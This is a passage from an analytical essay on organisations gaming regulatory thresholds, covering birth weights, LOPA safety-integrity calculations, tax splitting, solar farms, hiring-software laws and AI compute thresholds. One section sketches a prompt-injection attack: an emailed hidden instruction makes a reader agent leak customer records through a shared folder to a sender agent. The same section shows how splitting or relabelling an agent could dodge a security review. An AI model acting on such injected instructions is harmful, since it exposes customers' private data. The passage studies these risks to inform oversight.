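The records also allow better comparisons than most bunching studies have. Before 2003, hospitals already recorded fewer babies than expected just above 1,000 and 1,500 grams, perhaps because they wanted to report more very small babies or better survival among them. The imbalance grew sharply under the new payments and spread to other payment thresholds. Nothing similar happened at weights such as 1,100 or 1,300 grams, where the payment does not change, or among stillborn babies, for whom hospitals receive no payment for newborn care.

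Jürges and Köberlein estimate that hospitals moved about 12,000 babies into a lower weight band between 2003 and 2010 and were overpaid €114 million as a result. The yearly number rose from 562 to 2,012. Among the thresholds from 1,000 grams upwards, manipulation was more common where the payment jumped more. This link was much weaker within the same threshold over time, so the size of the payment may not be the only reason. Thresholds like 1,000 and 1,500 grams are also easier to remember than 875, where they found little change.

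Switzerland introduced a similar payment system in 2012. *Losing body weight for money* (Hochuli, 2020) found that hospitals there manipulated between 14 and 27 percent of birth weights around certain cutoffs, and did so more when they stood to gain more.

German staff altered only some of the weights that would have brought in more money. They were less likely to alter the weights of babies with a poor chance of survival, for whom the hospital might receive only a small flat fee. They were more likely to alter the weights of babies born especially early for their weight, who would probably need a longer stay. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives found it easier to cheat when the correct payment would not have covered the baby's care. Staff had some reason to feel this way, because each payment reflects the average cost of a whole weight band. A baby of 1,510 grams usually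 costs more to treat than one of 1,990 grams, but the hospital receives the same amount for both.

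## Choosing the assumptions: safety integrity levels

An engineer who works out how reliable a chemical plant's safety equipment must be has to estimate inputs such as the chance that spilled petrol will catch fire. The engineer has far less to measure than a midwife, who starts from a scale reading even when taking 20 grams off a birth weight.

The equipment carries out *safety functions*, automatic actions that prevent an accident, such as closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. The table shows how often a function may fail at each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs). It follows Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* and applies to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year.

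| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed | Factor by which it cuts the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A function that is allowed to fail more than one time in ten needs no SIL. Each higher level requires more rigorous design and testing, and usually costs more.

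### From a target to a SIL

To find the required SIL by layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers pick one accident, such as an overfilled tank that leads to a fatal fire, and a target, the highest frequency of that accident the company will tolerate. They then estimate how often an event that could start the accident (the *initiating event*) occurs and how likely each existing safeguard is to fail. The remaining inputs, the *conditional modifiers*, are the chances that the spill ignites, that somebody is nearby, and that this person dies.

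Multiplying all of these gives the frequency of fatal accidents without the new safety function. Dividing the target by that frequency gives the highest failure probability the new function may have:

allowed failure probability = target ÷ (initiating frequency × modifiers × failure probabilities of existing safeguards)

Suppose the target is one fatal accident in 100,000 years. The table shows what two analysts might make of the same tank.

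| Input or result | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the existing alarm fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the spill ignites | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that somebody is nearby | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that this person dies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 0.00125 | 0.00005 |
| How often the new function may fail | 0.8% | 20% |
| Required level | SIL 2 | None |

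The analysts disagree by a factor of five on each of two numbers. Together these differences make a factor of 25, which is wider than a SIL band.

Either view may be defensible. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recommend setting the chance that somebody is nearby at 0.1 if people spend less than an hour a day in the area, and at 0.5 if they spend one to eight hours there. (Bridges and Dowell helped to invent the method.) The paper also estimates that any figure in a LOPA is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so an analyst often can't tell which of two adjacent SILs is right.

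The result also depends on the method. According to *Risk Criteria Selection and the Impacts on the LOPA Process* (2016), several companies prefer to add up all the causes of an accident before comparing the total with the target, while basic LOPA takes one cause at a time. If three causes each lead to eight deaths in a million years, each would meet the target in the example when taken separately, but their total would miss it.

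LOPA has been partly a way to keep SILs down from the start. In the 1990s some early standards would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given type of accident, largely regardless of the protection a plant already had. Bridges and colleagues recall that some of LOPA's inventors wanted it as a defence against such rules. That was reasonable, since existing protection such as a working relief valve does reduce the risk. Fixed minimums still exist, for example in a Norwegian oil and gas guideline that Lundteigen and Rausand's *SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods* lists as an alternative to LOPA.

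### Fifteen studies of British fuel tanks

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The vapour exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. It was early on a Sunday, and nobody died. Bridges and colleagues point out that before the accident most analysts would have expected a petrol fire around the tank but no massive explosion, because they did not think petrol exploded easily. A LOPA done in 2004 would therefore have understated the danger even if nobody had been trying to keep the SIL down.

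The official investigators recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling, and companies with similar tanks sent LOPA studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator. The regulator's laboratory reviewed 15 of them, seven in detail. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, found that the modifiers lacked justification and tended to be lower than expected. Multiplied together, they ranged from about 0.0004 in one study to 0.07 in another, a difference of more than two SIL bands. (The review also lists a product of 0.36, but this comes from a misprint that turned a fatality probability of 1 into 10. The correct figure is 0.036.)

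The lowest product came from a petrol site that the review calls Company B. It put the chance of ignition at 0.09 because it assumed that only a tenth of ignition sources would be strong enough, but it gave no data for this. It also counted two petrol detectors it had not yet installed, which cut the chance of missing a spill from 0.75 to 0.019. Using more realistic values, Chambers and colleagues calculated that the site needed SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. But they thought Company B might also have overestimated how often its staff made mistakes, which would have raised the SIL.

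Because few people worked at the site, Company A assumed a low chance that anyone would be near the fire. It then counted the same fact again by assuming a low chance that the fire would kill them. The second figure should have been the chance that someone already in the fire's path would die. The mistake made no difference to the outcome here, since the calculated risk was about 50 times below the target.

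A more serious error was to break an event into steps and treat them as independent. Company D estimated how often a tank would overflow because a ship had brought too much fuel. It started with four deliveries a year and multiplied by the chances that the ship carried more than its documents showed, that an outside inspector missed this, that the operator monitoring the transfer missed it, and that a second operator watching the level gauge missed it. It then divided by nine, since any of nine tanks might overflow, but did not divide the target by nine. The result was one overflow in 300 million years. This multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently, but both operators appear to have relied on the same automatic gauge, so if it stuck, both would see the same wrong level.

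The companies also used very different rates for how often people fill the wrong tank. Company A's figures imply one unnoticed mistake in 100,000 transfers. Company B, which had analysed the task in detail, assumed 3.7 in 1,000. Company E had counted its mistakes over two years and found 0.76 a year in 960 transfers, or about 0.8 in 1,000. The three rates are not strictly comparable, because Company A's allows for a check by a second operator and Company E was blending petrol on site. Still, Company A assumed a rate about 80 times lower than the one Company E recorded.

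Company F's case shows how much the required SIL can depend on the target. The company used a corporate limit of three fatal accidents in 100,000 years, under which the new function could fail 21.6 percent of the time and needed no SIL. Chambers and colleagues suggested that a limit of one in a million years might be more suitable. With that target and the same inputs, the function could fail only 0.7 percent of the time, which is SIL 2.

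A company can test how much its result depends on its assumptions by changing them and recalculating. Only one of the 15 studies included such a sensitivity analysis, and it varied a single input.

### Were the companies avoiding SILs?

Most of these errors made the tanks look safer than they were, but that doesn't show anyone was aiming for a lower SIL. Chambers and colleagues did not look into motives. They took the documents at face value and knew little else about the sites. The sites also differed in risk. Kerosene is much harder to ignite than petrol, and a site with 40 deliveries a year has fewer chances to overfill a tank than one with 200.

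The recommendations are stronger evidence against deliberate avoidance. Eleven of the 15 studies advised the company to install a system with a SIL rating. Company D's consultant recommended SIL 2, although the calculation required only SIL 1. By the review's summary figures, six studies in all recommended SIL 2 when their calculations required less. Three of those calculations required SIL 1 and three required no SIL. An analyst who had skewed the inputs to save the client money would be unlikely to recommend the more expensive system.

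These companies may not be typical, though. The investigators had already called for high-integrity systems, and the companies knew the regulator would read their studies, so they had less to gain from a low number than a plant that keeps its LOPA in-house.

### Working back from the answer

Bridges and colleagues have seen analysts do it deliberately. They write that when the calculated accident frequency is too high, some analysts "cook" the numbers by adding modifiers, many of which may not apply to that accident. For example, some companies base their targets on the size of a spill, and those targets already allow for most spills killing nobody. An analyst who then multiplies by the chance of ignition is counting this twice. Bridges and colleagues partly blame the companies, because overly strict targets encourage the practice.

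This evidence comes from experienced consultants, who give no figures for how often such manipulation happens. They also believe that companies use LOPA far too much, and that the industry as a whole has tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it did not need. So even they don't think manipulation is the main reason LOPA results are wrong.

They offer one example from outside the chemical industry. They write that nuclear operators, to get a licence, had to show that a reactor would melt down no more than once in a million years, and that hundreds of calculations arrived at that figure. They count between five and eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or one every 1,100 to 1,800 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because it combines very different reactors and three of the eight accidents are unpublished. Analysts who had all overlooked the same dangers would also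 have reached similarly reassuring answers without working back from the required figure.

Other consultants describe numbers that are just as hard to defend, but attribute them to poor understanding. King (2015), in *LOPA*, quotes a real assessment whose modifiers multiplied to 0.000135, which cuts the calculated risk by a factor of more than 7,000. A safety function that reduced risk by that much would be in the SIL 3 band and would face intense scrutiny. King suggests looking closely at any LOPA in which the modifiers multiply to less than 0.01. Eleven of the 15 British studies met that criterion.

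The largest part of that reduction came from *time at risk*, the share of the year in which a fault could cause the accident. The assessment put it at 0.0027, or about one day a year. King calls this the most abused factor in LOPA. Bridges and colleagues show why with a chemical reaction that lasts eight hours and can run out of control if the cooling fails during a critical two-hour period. Counting only a quarter of all cooling failures understates the risk, because a pump that broke down in the first hour will still be broken when the critical period starts, unless somebody checks. Some plants do check, by running a dummy batch first, and they can fairly use the lower number.

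Analysts can also assume that people are more reliable than they are. King found that a LOPA team, assessing an accident that could have killed 16 people, had given an alarm the usual failure rate of one in ten. The plant's alarm manual rated the consequences of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, and did not tell the operator to turn off the heating, which had to be done within minutes. King thought it more reasonable to assume that the alarm would always fail.

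In *Where are your SIL assessments now?*, the consultant Fearnley recalls a team that wanted credit for operators pressing a compressor's emergency stop button when an alarm sounded. Fearnley asked the team to ring the control room. The operators said they would send someone to look at the machine and wait for the automatic trips, because restarting the plant would take 24 hours.

Fearnley has also had to veto a claim that someone would be near a hazard for at most two minutes per shift. Companies usually justify such low figures by promising to restrict access to the area. On later visits, Fearnley found that they hadn't put up the fences, or had only marked a line on the ground, with spare equipment stored beyond it. Fearnley doesn't think this was deliberate, and blames staff turnover and long lists of unfinished tasks. But the plant still ends up with a lower SIL than its actual risk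 requires.

The regulator's experience is similar. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) reports optimistic claims, especially about human reliability, and mistaken assumptions by teams that had worked at a desk without finding out how operators did the job. Chambers, who was in the group that assessed all the LOPA studies of British fuel depots after Buncefield, thought the data on human reliability were slowly improving.

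Earlier drafts would help to separate these explanations, because the final version of a LOPA would look the same under both. An analyst who misunderstands time at risk will use it wrongly in any LOPA, including those that would meet the target without it, whereas one who is working back from the answer will add it only after the first calculation has missed the target. The European bank's archive revealed this second behaviour in loan officers because it held every attempt.

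### When caution produces the wrong SIL

Revising the inputs can also be right. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) argues that companies often get a higher SIL than they need because they follow LOPA's rules too strictly. The main example is a pressure vessel that could burst if it overfills, with a target of one death in a million years. A sensible first calculation allows the new safety function to fail 0.83 percent of the time, which is SIL 2. Beedle then varies the assumptions.

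| Assumption | Required level |
|---|---|
| First calculation | SIL 2 |
| Leave out all modifiers | SIL 3 |
| Set the target at one death in 100,000 years | SIL 1 |
| Keep the original target, but count a pressure controller that shares a computer system with the level controller | SIL 1 |
| Also allow for operators using the pressure controller every six weeks, so that they would notice if it had failed | None |

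Between the strictest and the most generous set of assumptions, the calculated risk differs by a factor of 4,000.

Some standard inputs do look too cautious. Analysts routinely assume that an ordinary control loop, such as the sensor and valve that keep a liquid level steady, fails dangerously once in ten years. A site with 200 loops would then have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks. Beedle doubts that operators see that many. The first calculation also assumes that the vessel will certainly burst at 1.6 times its design pressure, although vessels of this kind typically fail at 2.3 to 4 times design pressure.

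Too much caution can make a plant less safe if it diverts money from a greater danger. Beedle compares the vessel, which stands in a remote area, with a heater that workers light from a panel right beside it. For the heater, the chances of ignition and of somebody being present are both 1. A company that also uses 1 for the vessel will overstate the vessel's risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and may spend money on the vessel that it should have spent on moving the heater's control panel.

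The same inputs can be too optimistic elsewhere. Beedle assumes that the vessel's relief valve fails one time in 100. Bridges and colleagues report that staff at several companies had accidentally left a valve beside the relief valve closed 1 to 4 percent of the time, even though a tag showed it as sealed open. An industry guidebook's committee therefore decided that relief valves with such a valve beside them should count as failing one time in ten until the site proves otherwise. If that rate applied to Beedle's vessel, the first calculation would give SIL 3.

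Beedle does not want to change the rules of LOPA, and warns against relying heavily on modifiers. Beedle advises understanding a result before spending money on it. In the example, a new impeller for the feed pump would lower the maximum pressure enough that the vessel could no longer burst, and the plant would not need the SIL 2 function. A company that simply bought the SIL 2 system might never have thought of this real improvement.

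The vessel's safety function is allowed to fail 0.83 percent of the time, close to the 1 percent that separates SIL 2 from SIL 1. Beedle also suggests rounding this limit up to 1 percent, which is harder to judge. It would save a lot of money and raise the calculated risk only from 1 to 1.2 deaths in a million years. Given how uncertain the inputs are, this is probably sensible for one vessel. But a company has a reason to look for such savings only when a result requires the more expensive level.

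Reviewing only the expensive results does harm even if every correction is right. Suppose that 100 functions all need SIL 2, and that honest analysts put 60 of them at SIL 2, 20 at SIL 3 and 20 at SIL 1. The company reviews the 20 at SIL 3 because they are expensive, and correctly lowers them to SIL 2. Nobody checks the 20 at SIL 1, because nobody is unhappy with them. The remaining errors all leave functions with too little protection, although nobody has entered a false number. Requests for a second interview in Georgia were lopsided in the same way.

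### Claiming to have met a SIL

Once a company knows which SIL it needs, it has to show that its equipment reaches that level, and this claim can also be too optimistic. Redmill, writing when the use of SILs was still fairly new, explains that engineers can use past failures to estimate how often simple hardware wears out. They can't do this for design mistakes or software faults, and testing software for long enough to prove a very low failure rate is impractical. The standards therefore require more rigorous development for a higher SIL, but this doesn't guarantee that the finished system will be reliable enough.

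Redmill describes people calling a system "SIL 2" when they had only estimated its failure rate, sometimes optimistically, and had not followed the required process. Others wrongly assumed that following the process meant a system had reached SIL 2. Suppliers had also begun to advertise products such as a "SIL 3 pump", although a SIL makes sense only for a particular safety function in a particular plant. Fearnley later met many project and site staff who believed that if they bought parts with a SIL rating, the whole installation would meet that SIL.

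Redmill mostly blames poor training and standards that define SILs in different ways, and doesn't discuss analysts who adjust the inputs of a LOPA. But engineers can also overestimate a system's safety when they apply the standards correctly. Bridges and colleagues object that the usual calculation covers only the instruments and leaves out human errors, such as forgetting to switch the system back on after maintenance. They think that including these errors can lower a function's rating from SIL 3 to SIL 1.

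Somebody once told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". A British defence standard allowed engineers to combine lower levels into a higher one, under strict conditions about independence. The speaker was using a different standard, which had no such rule.

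## Splitting or reclassifying a system to stay below a line

Companies more often divide something large so that each part stays below a threshold than add up small things to reach one, as in the idea that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3".

### Japanese companies and a tax threshold

When Japan introduced a 3 percent value-added tax in April 1989, it spared small businesses much of the paperwork. A business normally owed the tax collected on its sales minus the tax paid on its purchases. If its sales two years earlier were under 500 million yen (about $3.3 million), it could instead assume that its purchases came to 80 percent of its sales, and so pay 0.6 percent of sales.

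Under that assumption, any business that bought less than the assumed share kept some of the tax it collected. Manufacturers' purchases averaged about 65 percent of their sales. A typical manufacturer with sales of 500 million yen collected 15 million yen in tax, paid 9.75 million in tax on its purchases and owed the government 3 million, so it kept 2.25 million yen a year. Once its sales passed the line, it kept nothing. A company with sales of a billion yen could therefore gain about 4.5 million yen a year by splitting in half.

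Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, looked for this behaviour among publicly traded Japanese companies and their subsidiaries, about 14,800 corporations a year. He compared their sales in 1988 and 1990, reweighting the 1990 companies to match the 1988 ones in age, size, industry and region. The density of companies at the 500 million yen line rose by 12.4 percent, and changes in the mix of companies explained almost none of the increase. The density fell between 560 million and 1.08 billion yen, where splitting pays best because both halves can qualify. When Onji repeated the test on data from 1998 and 2000, after the line had moved, he found no significant difference.

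The evidence for this pattern is modest. In the main analysis, the increase just below the line was significant only at the 10 percent level, though it became clearer with less smoothing. Companies in industries with more to gain did not visibly respond more. A group can also get under a line without splitting anything, for example by crediting some of one company's sales to another.

New companies are better evidence of splitting. Onji estimated that the tax influenced the founding of 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the new corporations in these groups between July 1988 and March 1991. A saving of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to motivate splitting, at least for the smaller groups.

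In November 1988, for example, as the tax bill was going through parliament, the trucking group S-Line founded a subsidiary that shared its address, telephone number and company representative with an existing one. Together the two had sales of 529 million yen, 29 million over the line. S-Line set up a third company in 1990 and merged it with the older subsidiary in 1994, after the government had reduced the tax advantage.

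Japan had rules against splitting a business to stay below a tax threshold, but companies could easily get round them. The tax office treated a parent and its offshoot as one business only if the parent had set up the offshoot with assets other than cash and related parties closely held the shares. Even then, an offshoot classified in a different industry counted separately in later years.

Onji estimated that splitting cost the government 22 billion yen in 1990. This was 3.4 percent of the total cost of favourable treatment for small businesses, so most of the money went to businesses that had not split.

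### Solar farms of 49.9 megawatts

From 2008, any solar farm in England with a capacity of more than 50 megawatts had to go through a national planning process meant for major infrastructure. Smaller farms needed only the local council's permission, which is quicker and cheaper to get. Solar Energy UK, the industry's trade body, counted 174 projects at 49.9 megawatts, built or in development, and none between 50 and 99.9.

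Some of these developers presumably chose a smaller farm than they would have liked. If capacity stands for a farm's effect on its surroundings, this is partly a real improvement, since a smaller farm takes up less land. But the line applies to the power a farm can send out, not the number of panels. Local Government Lawyer's *Clarity on solar overplanting* describes a project whose panels could generate 78.54 megawatts but whose output to the grid would stay at 49.9. Developers have good reasons to install extra panels, because panels seldom run at full power and weaken with age, but the extra panels are still visible to the neighbours.

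Other developers may have split a project. In 2022 Newark and Sherwood District Council received applications for two 49.9-megawatt solar farms on adjacent sites. The same agent submitted both, for two companies with the same address, and the sites had the same landowner. The council asked the Planning Inspectorate, which handles applications for national projects, whether to treat them as one project.

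The reply, the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022), listed facts that might matter, including whether the farms would share a grid connection, whether the same firm would run and maintain them, and whether one contractor would build both at the same time. The developer said that the farms would operate independently. The inspectorate noted that people would probably see a single solar park, but it had no power to decide the question and knew of no court that had decided it. A developer can also change the listed facts fairly easily, for example by hiring a different contractor for each farm.

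Energy-Storage.news' *UK planning law changes could help mega-projects clear 'significant hurdle'* reports that respondents to an earlier government consultation gave examples of battery developers who had also capped projects at 49.9 megawatts or split them into several projects of that size.

The threshold for solar farms rose from 50 to 100 megawatts on 31 December 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026). The government's main reason was that panels had improved since 2008, so a mid-sized farm now exceeded the old threshold. A minister also told Parliament that the old threshold was causing "market distortion". Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025) records the complaint that developers had capped a large number of projects just below it, possibly wasting good sites and grid connections.

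A new bunch of projects will probably form at 99.9 megawatts, though it should be smaller if fewer developers want farms of that size. The question of which projects to add together has also come back. TLT's *Infrastructure planning blog 22* discusses whether a wind farm and a solar farm on the same site count towards one total. TLT thinks the government meant each technology to have its own limit of 100 megawatts. If so, a developer could build 90 megawatts of each side by side without national approval.

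### When a safety standard permits splitting

Car engineers are allowed to split a safety requirement openly, under conditions that Japan's tax office and England's planners did not impose. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. These automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) depend on how badly a fault could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could stay in control.

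The standard lets engineers divide a level D requirement between two components that they develop to level B. Each component must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Engineers label each component B(D), so that anyone who works on it later can see that the original requirement was level D. The complete system must still meet the level D target for random hardware failures.

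Suppose a car's powered sliding door must never open while the car is moving. One control unit ignores the "open" button above walking speed, and a separate unit cuts power to the door's motor above the same speed. If each fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million.

Suppose that both units get the car's speed from the same sensor, which wrongly reports a standstill one time in 10,000. When it does, both units allow the door to open. The combined failure rate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the engineers calculated, although each unit works as designed. The two operators at the British fuel depot had the same problem, because both relied on the same level gauge.

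A shared sensor is easy to spot on a diagram. Two units can also share a power supply, or a programming mistake if both run the same code. One can interfere with the other, for example by flooding their shared network. The standard therefore requires engineers to look for such *dependent failures* before they claim the lower levels.

The main difference from the solar farms is that a carmaker has to show that its two components are independent before it may treat them separately, whereas a developer with two applications could treat its farms as separate until somebody objected. But the carmaker's own engineers usually do that analysis, and a second sensor costs money, so they have some reason not to look too hard for ways the components depend on each other.

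### Hiring software in New York City

Reclassification can be cheaper still, since the owner keeps the system as it is and decides that the rule does not cover it.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers software that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

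An employer can leave the law's scope without changing the software. The law applies if a firm gives a weight of 34 percent to an automated score, 33 percent to an interview and 33 percent to a work sample. If the firm moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law no longer applies, but the firm will hire almost exactly the same people. Before the rules were final, civil society groups warned of this kind of loophole, while software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions.

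For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a motivated job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to employers, the research team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

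The data can't show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law. Some employers use no such software. Others may have sent their notices by email, posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or never heard of the law. Others use the software but have decided that it falls outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the city's other employers.

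Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in the city. One employer had posted an audit on its website but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. None of this proves bad faith, since a firm that really does let its managers decide would also say that the law did not apply to it.

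The results of the published audits also looked suspiciously good. Auditors calculate a group's *impact ratio* by dividing the rate at which a tool selects that group by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but American discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8.

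Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, though the employers may have been using fair ones. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the city took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Withholding an audit is a reasonable risk under the law, because the maximum fine is $547,500 a year and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more.

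The city did little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, which found that the city's consumer and worker protection agency had examined 32 companies' audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

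The agency has since agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That could help it detect reclassification, because an inspector who watches a recruiter work can see how much the recruiter relies on the score. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the agency will enforce the law more aggressively overall under its new commissioner.

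### Listed systems that are not high-risk

The EU's AI Act gives providers a similar choice but requires them to record it. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and normally treats any system for those uses as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documents and design it so that people can oversee it.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider can claim the exception if the system does one of the following:

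- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of something a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a human assessment;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever else it does.

Software that puts every CV into the same format should clearly qualify, and software that ranks the applicants should not. A tool that summarises each CV in three sentences for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its provider can call this preparatory work, but if the recruiter has one afternoon to read 300 applications, the summaries may determine who gets an interview. The provider makes the assessment before selling the tool and may never learn how recruiters use it.

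An amendment in July 2026 left this exception in place. The European Commission had proposed that providers who use the exception no longer have to register their systems, but the proposal failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers must still enter the system in an EU database, though with less information than before. They must also write down their reasons for using the exception before putting the system on the market, and show them to the authorities on request. The Act allows fines for providers who misclassify a system to avoid the rules. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

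Registration makes claims of exemption visible. The researchers in New York could not tell an exempt employer from one that was breaking the law, but a European regulator will be able to count the exemptions in the database and inspect a sample. The regulator won't find providers who decide that their systems are not on the list at all, since they have nothing to register.

The rules for listed systems apply only from 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how providers will use the exception.

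### Dividing an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, databases or a web browser. A company could decide which agents need a full security review by assigning points to each permission an agent has and adding them up. Suppose the threshold is eight points and a team wants an agent to answer customers' emails.

| Permission | Points | One agent | Reader | Sender |
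|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Read incoming email | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Send email outside the company | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Use a shared folder | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The single agent needs a review. The team can avoid the review by building two agents, a reader that leaves draft replies in a shared folder and a sender that posts them. Both score below the threshold.

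Splitting the agent leaves the danger the same. An attacker can still email the company a hidden instruction to copy out the customer records. If the reader obeys, it puts the records in the folder, and the sender emails them to the attacker. The harm is possible because a stranger's email can cause private data to leave the company, and the split only adds a step to that process. It may even increase the risk slightly, because the records could also leak from the folder.

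The team could also keep the single agent and describe its permissions more mildly. If they list the email permission as "deliver notifications" and a reviewer gives that one point, the total falls from ten to seven, but the agent still has the same login and can send the same emails. "Read-only" access to a folder may also be far riskier than it sounds if the folder contains a password.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a real rule of this kind, though it counts three properties instead of points. The properties are handling untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these in one session unless a person supervises it. The sender has all three, because the shared folder contains text that a stranger influenced. The reader and sender can still appear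 to pass if the team treats the folder as internal and its contents as trustworthy.

Dividing an agent can also make it safer. Suppose the sender accepts only a customer number and one of four codes from the reader. Each code stands for a fixed reply, such as "your order is late", which goes only to the address on file. An attacker may still trigger the wrong reply but can no longer get the records. As with the sliding door, safety depends on whether a failure in one part can spread to the other.

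No published field evidence shows teams splitting agents or softening permissions to get through a review. The examples above show only that such a score would make this possible. A team may also have ordinary reasons to use several agents, such as giving each a simpler job.

The closest evidence comes from Android phones, whose apps also need permissions. In 2015 Android 6.0 began asking users for sensitive permissions while an app was running, so they could refuse one and still use the app. Apps built for an older version could still ask for everything at installation. Mayya and Viswanathan, in *Delaying Informed Consent*, found that developers whose apps asked for more permissions than they needed tended to delay upgrading them, which kept the apps under the easier rule.

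Other apps combined their permissions. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon, Feal and colleagues tested more than 88,000 Android apps. They found that code from Baidu and Salmonads, running in an app with permission to read a phone's identifying number, could save that number to the phone's memory card. The same code in an app without permission could then read the number from the card, which served the same purpose as the shared folder in the example.

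App developers can earn money from personal data, while an employee who deploys an agent may just want to finish a project. If a review takes six weeks, that employee could still be tempted to split or reclassify the system to avoid it.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

Laws on the most powerful AI models mostly start from how much computation developers used to train a model, rather than from what the model can do, which is difficult to score. Developers measure this *training compute* in arithmetic operations.

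Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". Under the current text, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the line, or after it becomes clear that it will (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

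California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its line at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue line after amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

A developer can estimate training compute in advance by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's line of 10²⁵, while the same model trained on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under it. A developer who stops at 16 trillion tokens stays below the line, as solar developers do when they build 49.9-megawatt farms, and the model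 will be nearly as capable.

A developer could also try to divide the training by using 6 × 10²⁴ operations, naming the result, and then training it for another 6 × 10²⁴ as a "new" model. This doesn't work under the EU's AI Act, which counts cumulative compute, here 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act's preamble includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and for generating artificial training data. SB 53 also adds the compute for a developer's later modifications to that of the original training.

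Splitting the work between companies is harder to deal with, because if one firm releases a model and another trains it further, somebody has to decide when the second firm becomes responsible. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, the second firm generally becomes responsible when it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A firm can stay below this threshold too, for example by using 30 percent.

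Some methods improve a model without adding much to its own training compute. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, so the small model benefits from the computation that went into the large one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which uses more computation only after training. There are good commercial reasons for both methods, so using them is not evidence that a developer is trying to avoid a threshold.

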